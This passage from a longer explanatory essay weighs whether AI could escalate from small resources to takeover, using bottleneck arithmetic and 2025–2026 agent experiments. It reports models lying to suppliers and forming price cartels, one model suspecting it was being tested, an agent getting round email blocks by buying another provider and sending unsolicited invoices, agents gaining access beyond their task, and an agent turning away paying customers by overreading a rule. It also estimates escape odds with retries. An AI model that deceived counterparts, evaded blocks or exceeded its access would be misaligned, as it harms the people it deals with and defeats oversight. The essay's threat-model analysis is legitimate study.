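Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The paper charts opinions about AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between an AI's abilities and their effects. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take only the potential seriously, because they expect a superintelligence to overcome every obstacle.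 Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously.

They now plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, and expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly. But they still think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also want a wide range of defences, including a society that can withstand harm, because they do not want to rely only on giving AI the right goals.

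Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon may forget that clinical trials take years, while someone who points this out may treat it as the end of the discussion. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether people could speed up the trials, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. This is sensible, but it means some of the obstacles are temporary. Others would restrain only those who obey the law. An AI acting against people would not wait for a regulator to approve its experiments, though the experiments would still take time.

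### When more intelligence stops helping

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking how much more could be done with more intelligence, just as economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. Amodei calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". Once intelligence is plentiful, other things become scarce and limit what more intelligence can add. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes Amodei's example of an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots if it has run out of planes.

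*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five limits that Amodei names:

- Experiments take real time, for example while cells grow.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected yet.
- Some systems are so complex that even a very intelligent mind cannot predict them well.
- People may resist a change, or a process may require their involvement.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

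Complexity limits even very good predictions. Suppose a small error in measuring the weather doubles every two days. Measuring 1,000 times more accurately allows for about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so forecasts reach only about 20 days further ahead. In real weather, the gain is smaller because the smallest errors grow faster. An AI that planned a takeover in a hundred exact steps might fail for a similar reason, but it could watch what happened and change its plan. In a conflict, it would only have to cope with surprises better than its opponents did.

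Grace also asks how much headroom each task has, meaning how much better than the best humans anyone could do it. Noughts and crosses has none, because a good player never loses. Forks are perhaps already 95% as good as they could be. She expects more headroom in contests, where being slightly better than the opponent can be enough to win, and in work that can be sped up just by thinking faster.

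Physical technologies differ in how close they are to their theoretical limits. In a discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, one side notes that electric motors and pumps often run at around 90% efficiency, so even a perfect motor would deliver only 11% more power from the same electricity. A critic calls this example "cherry picked" and mentions heat pumps. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but ordinary ones deliver only a few.

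Chollet doubts that intelligence itself has much room to improve. Noahpinion quotes him comparing this to making a ball rounder, which brings less benefit as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. But Chollet grants that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed and perfect memory. For someone worried about losing control, it makes little difference whether an AI wins by being more intelligent or by thinking much faster.

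Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasters are already almost as accurate as the available data allows. The writer Scott Alexander replied that evolution did not select our ancestors for forecasting, so it would be surprising if humans had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people using polls, computers and AI, not human brains alone. This makes their prediction more plausible but less reassuring about AI that acts without people, because the prediction concerns how well people can do with AI's help.

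Amodei does not conclude from these limits that AI will change little, and Kapoor and colleagues link to the same essay as an example of AI executives predicting a century of progress in a few years. In a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that AI will probably help build better AI, but with less effect than people might imagine because other factors will eventually hold it back. A critic in the same discussion doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these limits. How much that would matter depends on how much of a project the limits take up.

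### If a fifth of the work cannot go faster

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which 80% is thinking and 20% is building and testing that no amount of thinking can shorten. If thinking becomes S times faster, the speed-up for the whole project, worked out as for Yudkowsky's fast-thinking researchers, is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/S).

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

| Speed of thinking | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
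|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 years | 3.6 |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 years | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 years | 5 |

Going from 10 to 100 times faster saves about nine months. After that, even unlimited speed saves only one more month, because the two years of building and testing remain.

The usual reply is that a more intelligent mind would find another route, which could shorten the 20%. Suppose twelve of those 24 months go to testing designs that fail, eight to waiting for equipment, and four to a chemical process that nobody can speed up. A better designer might avoid the failed tests, leaving twelve months and making the project ten times faster than the original. Renting existing equipment might also cut the eight-month wait to two, leaving six months and making the project 20 times faster. Even with no wait, the four-month process would limit the speed-up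 to 30 times, unless the AI found a way to do without it.

Cleverness can therefore greatly increase the maximum speedup, but only by removing particular delays. People opposing the AI can also add delays. If they introduced checks that took another 12 months, the original 24 months would become 36, and the project could be at most 3.3 times faster.

Jones's model of research gives a higher ceiling in some cases, because it lets researchers move money between tasks. If a share s of spending goes on tasks that machines do, and machines become infinitely good at those tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of

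(1 − s)⁻²

when bottlenecks are about as strong as in Amdahl's law. With s at 80%, that is 25 times instead of five. The first factor of five comes from the time saved. The second comes from spending the whole budget on the remaining work, which previously got a fifth of it. Extra money helps only if people can speed that work up by spending more. Five laboratories can run five experiments at once, but they cannot finish a two-year trial in five months.

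Jones takes the share now spent on machines and other non-labour costs to be about a third, which gives a speed-up of only 2.25 times. If AI can do only half of the tasks in that share, the speed-up falls to 1.44 times. Progress becomes much faster when AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely capable machines, taking over a quarter of human research tasks makes progress four times as fast, and taking over 90% makes it 225 times as fast. To speed up progress tenfold, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however intelligent it was.

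These results depend on how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones cites earlier work on hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found bottlenecks of about this strength in the typical field, though it measured differences between people, not machines. He also notes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in particle physics or drug development.

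An AI could therefore gain money, software and influence over people much faster than it could gain factories. Physical delays would also hold back the people trying to stop it, so the delays alone don't determine who would win. But suppose the ten-year project were an AI's attempt to build its own power stations and robot factories. Even unlimited thinking speed would leave two years of construction, during which people could see the buildings going up.

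## What AI agents have done with small starting resources

Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents small sums of money and watched how they used them. These tests are the most direct evidence on the fourth premise, that an agent with few means can obtain more. But they are much more limited than the scenario the argument describes. No AI has tried to build its own power station, and people chose the agents' goals, opened their bank accounts and could stop them at any time.

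### A vending machine and $500

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has run the best-known of these tests. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the original version, in which a language model managed a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was simple, but the models often did worse the longer they ran.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It looks for suppliers online, orders stock by email, moves the goods into the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers overcharge, cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The best models keep working at the same rate all year and get good prices by haggling or finding another supplier.

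The table combines that leaderboard with the scores in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), as of late September 2026. The last row is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, as reported by Epoch AI.

| Model | Balance after a year | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
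| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | $63,000 | 126 |

GPT-6 Astra doubled its money about five times but reached only a quarter of the human estimate. Newer models usually do better. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and Grok went from losing nearly everything to making $10,000 within four versions. But Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on general tests, came only 12th in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 had read the paper about the benchmark and suspected that it was taking a test. When a supplier closed, it thought somebody had set a trap. It also placed such small orders that it missed the wholesale prices. Because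 it suspected a test, its score may be a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed was real.

The rules of Vending-Bench leave little room for escalation, despite the 31-fold gain. Each model has one machine, so once it is full of well-chosen stock, more money can't buy more sales. Customers also turn up without the model's effort, in numbers that depend on the price, the weather and the season. The profit is imaginary, but running a year of the benchmark costs $810 in real fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

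Some models improved their bargaining position by lying. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price that supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false quote. In a version where several models run machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Astra made the most money of all the models without ever lying.

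### A real shop in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of job with real goods in *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two sellers of Dutch specialities that an employee had asked for. But it lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees had talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run the business.

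The second phase, whose results came out that December, used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. This time the business made a profit, The Decoder reports, though people could still manipulate the AI and it still made legal mistakes. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic changed the model, its instructions, its tools and the division of roles all at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the smarter models. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of better brains and better tools in human history, but here somebody could do so by giving the old model the new tools.

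Even the profitable version didn't have to find premises or customers. It sold to people who worked in the building, and other people stocked the shelves. Mona, an AI agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café in 2026, didn't have to find premises either. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Andon Labs gave Mona a budget and full authority over the café. But Andon Labs signed the lease, which an agent that had escaped from its owners would have trouble doing.

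### Businesses that had to find customers

The results are much worse when agents have to find their own buyers. Bottleneck Labs, a company that experiments with AI agents, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simple iPhone app with 61 users, $350 and 24 hours to make the business grow. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the model finished with 66 users, $250.50 left and no new revenue. It made several sensible changes to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach potential users.

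In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address, a way to take card payments and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined $2,100 fell to $1,740, and running the models cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800 more. Most of the agents slept more than half the time, one of them for over 40 hours without a break.

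Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came closest to escalation. It emailed people offering to check their published software for faults. When its email provider stopped it from sending more, it spent some of its money on a second provider and sent another 113 messages before that one blocked it too. It then sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 through the payments company Stripe, because Stripe delivers invoices by email and had not yet blocked anything. People complained, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

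Qwen used one resource to get another, then found a third when the second ran out. This is a small example of what the fourth premise describes. It also fits what the critics expect, because every new resource belonged to a company or depended on people's patience, and Qwen exhausted each one in less than three days.

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs ran a more careful test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with newer models and a ban on unsolicited messages. Three models each thought up and ran five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and a browser, and had to offer something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. The last column of the table shows each model's revenue divided by its five businesses' total spending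 (their revenue plus their losses).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $0.09 |

Astra came first by doing hardly anything. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Fable was the only agent that sold steadily, mostly funeral programmes and energy reports for builders.

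Revenue per dollar spent works like the multiplication factor k in Fermi's pile. If every dollar spent brings back 41 cents and the agent spends that too, each starting dollar funds about $1.70 of total spending before the money runs out. But Fable may have been closer to breaking even than its losses suggest. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while businesses that people run typically manage about 4%. At 4%, with the same clicks and costs, its revenue would have been about $1,640 against spending of $1,710, or 96 cents on the dollar. This estimate is generous because extra orders cost money to fulfil. A slightly better agent might still get back more than it spends and have something to reinvest, but limited demand for funeral programmes would soon stop even a profitable business from growing.

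None of these tests gave people the same tasks, so the results are poor evidence that agents are worse than people at starting a business. Most people who started one with $1,000 would probably also be losing money three days later. The results are still good evidence that 2026 models could not reliably make money from a few hundred dollars in a few days.

### Copying themselves to other computers

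For an AI acting without permission, keeping itself running somewhere else could matter more than making money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves onto new computers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, finds that success rates on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

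A model's chance of escaping depends on how many steps an escape takes and how often the model can retry them, as well as on its success rate on test tasks. Suppose an escape required four steps, each about as hard as a typical test task and independent of the others. A model with a 5% success rate would complete all four about six times in a million, while a model with a 60% rate would do so 13% of the time. If the second model could try every step up to three times, its chance would rise to 77%. The chance of escape therefore depends heavily on whether anybody notices the failed attempts, and a test in which failing has no consequences can't measure that.

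An agent's access to a service also depends on what it is willing to do. In the Andon Labs business test, some websites required a date of birth. Neon twice made one up. Fable refused because that would be a false statement about identity. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. All three could presumably have entered a date, so some of what looks like inability in these experiments is restraint. That is reassuring about these models, but a future model might lack this restraint.

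### Getting people to help

An agent without hands could make up for that by persuading people to help it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The conversations were in writing, which suits a language model, whereas canvassers normally speak to people, often in person. But an AI with only an internet connection would also be working in text, and any money it persuaded people to give it would be a resource.

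Researchers had recruited these people and arranged the conversations. In ordinary life, an AI must first get someone to discuss the subject, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows how much harder this makes persuasion. The three researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everybody) whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion.

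Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In a separate survey experiment, one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert campaign moved an average person past about 1.4% of the population, and the open conversation moved them past about 14%. The chatbots in the covert campaign were still able to persuade people, but they rarely had an opportunity to do so.

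The two studies' findings are compatible. AI is very persuasive once a conversation on the subject has begun, but an AI looking for allies would have to start that conversation, and the other person might then report it. The covert effect is small, but a shift of 1.4 points could decide a close vote if nearly every voter used the same chatbot. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic partly because few people feel strongly about it, so the effect on a choice between well-known candidates would probably be smaller.

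Nobody in either study was asked to do anything risky or disloyal. Someone's willingness to give a few dollars after a pleasant exchange doesn't show that they would agree to hold property for an escaped AI.

### Getting more out of the same machines

Yudkowsky's account of rapid self-improvement assumes that an AI could get much more out of existing hardware. The best recent example of this comes from codebreaking. Much of internet security relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. Researchers track this difficulty by trying to factor a published list of challenge numbers, known as the RSA numbers.

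The record for factoring RSA numbers had stood since February 2020 at RSA-250, which has 829 binary digits (bits). Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, puts the work at roughly 2,700 core-years (one processor core running for 2,700 years), spread over tens of thousands of machines. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, according to Gudipati (2026), *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, a note on one of the number's two prime factors. Cook's *New RSA number factored* gives the length of RSA-260 as 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that both men used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors (GPUs) and ran it on idle machines.

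For the usual method, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, 862 bits takes about 2.6 times as much work as 829 bits, and 896 bits takes about 6.7 times as much. The second of the new records would have taken roughly 18,000 core-years on 2020 processors. Two people with AI agents set it using otherwise idle hardware.

Agents helped put spare computing capacity to use, much as Karnofsky and Shulman feared. But Lu and Weis picked the target and supervised the work, and the agents didn't have to persuade anyone to let them use the computers. The gain was also limited, because moving a program from ordinary processors to GPUs can make it much faster but only works once.

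### What people had already supplied

The table separates the agents' contributions from what people gave them.

| Test | Supplied by people | Added by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, a machine and simulated customers | Up to $15,015 in simulated profit |
| Project Vend | A shop, customers and someone to stock it | A loss, then a profit with newer models and tools |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $15,000, bank accounts and web hosting | 12 sales and a loss of $2,742 |
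| AISI's replication tests | The tasks and computers to attempt them on | 60% success by 2025 |
| Persuasion studies | Participants and a platform | Donations and changed opinions |
| RSA records | The goal, software and idle machines | Faster use of the machines |

In every row of the table, people supplied the goal, and in every business test they also supplied a bank account, which is one of the hardest things for software to get honestly. The agents did best where people had supplied the most. With a stocked machine or a waiting audience, they were competent and sometimes better than experts. They did worst when they had to find customers among strangers, which is also the situation closest to that of an AI acting alone.

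Agents also sometimes go beyond the resources people give them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many OpenAI agents had coordinated without permission and gained access to systems outside their task.

These results give the fourth premise some support. Agents bought services, hired out their work and got people to hand over money despite having no hands, and the newer models are mostly better at this. But no agent in these tests has yet repeatedly used one gain to make a larger one. Qwen tried but was blocked, Fable spent more than it earned, and the agents running vending machines had no option to buy a second machine.

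That failure isn't strong evidence against the premise, because the tests gave escalation little chance to happen. The real businesses ran for about three days, and people shut down the agents that behaved most aggressively. Our ancestors wouldn't have shown any escalation in 77 hours of chipping stones either. An AI's supposed advantage is speed, so three days without progress is stronger evidence against an AI than it would be against an ape, but the agents spent some of that time waiting for customers to click on an advertisement.

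A better test would let agents keep their earnings, spend them freely and run for years, using models that didn't try to guess what the examiner was looking for. Researchers could work up to this gradually, for example by letting a profitable agent open a second shop and measuring whether it opened a third more quickly. They would need to keep the power to close the shops, and an agent that knew this might behave differently from one that believed nobody could close them.
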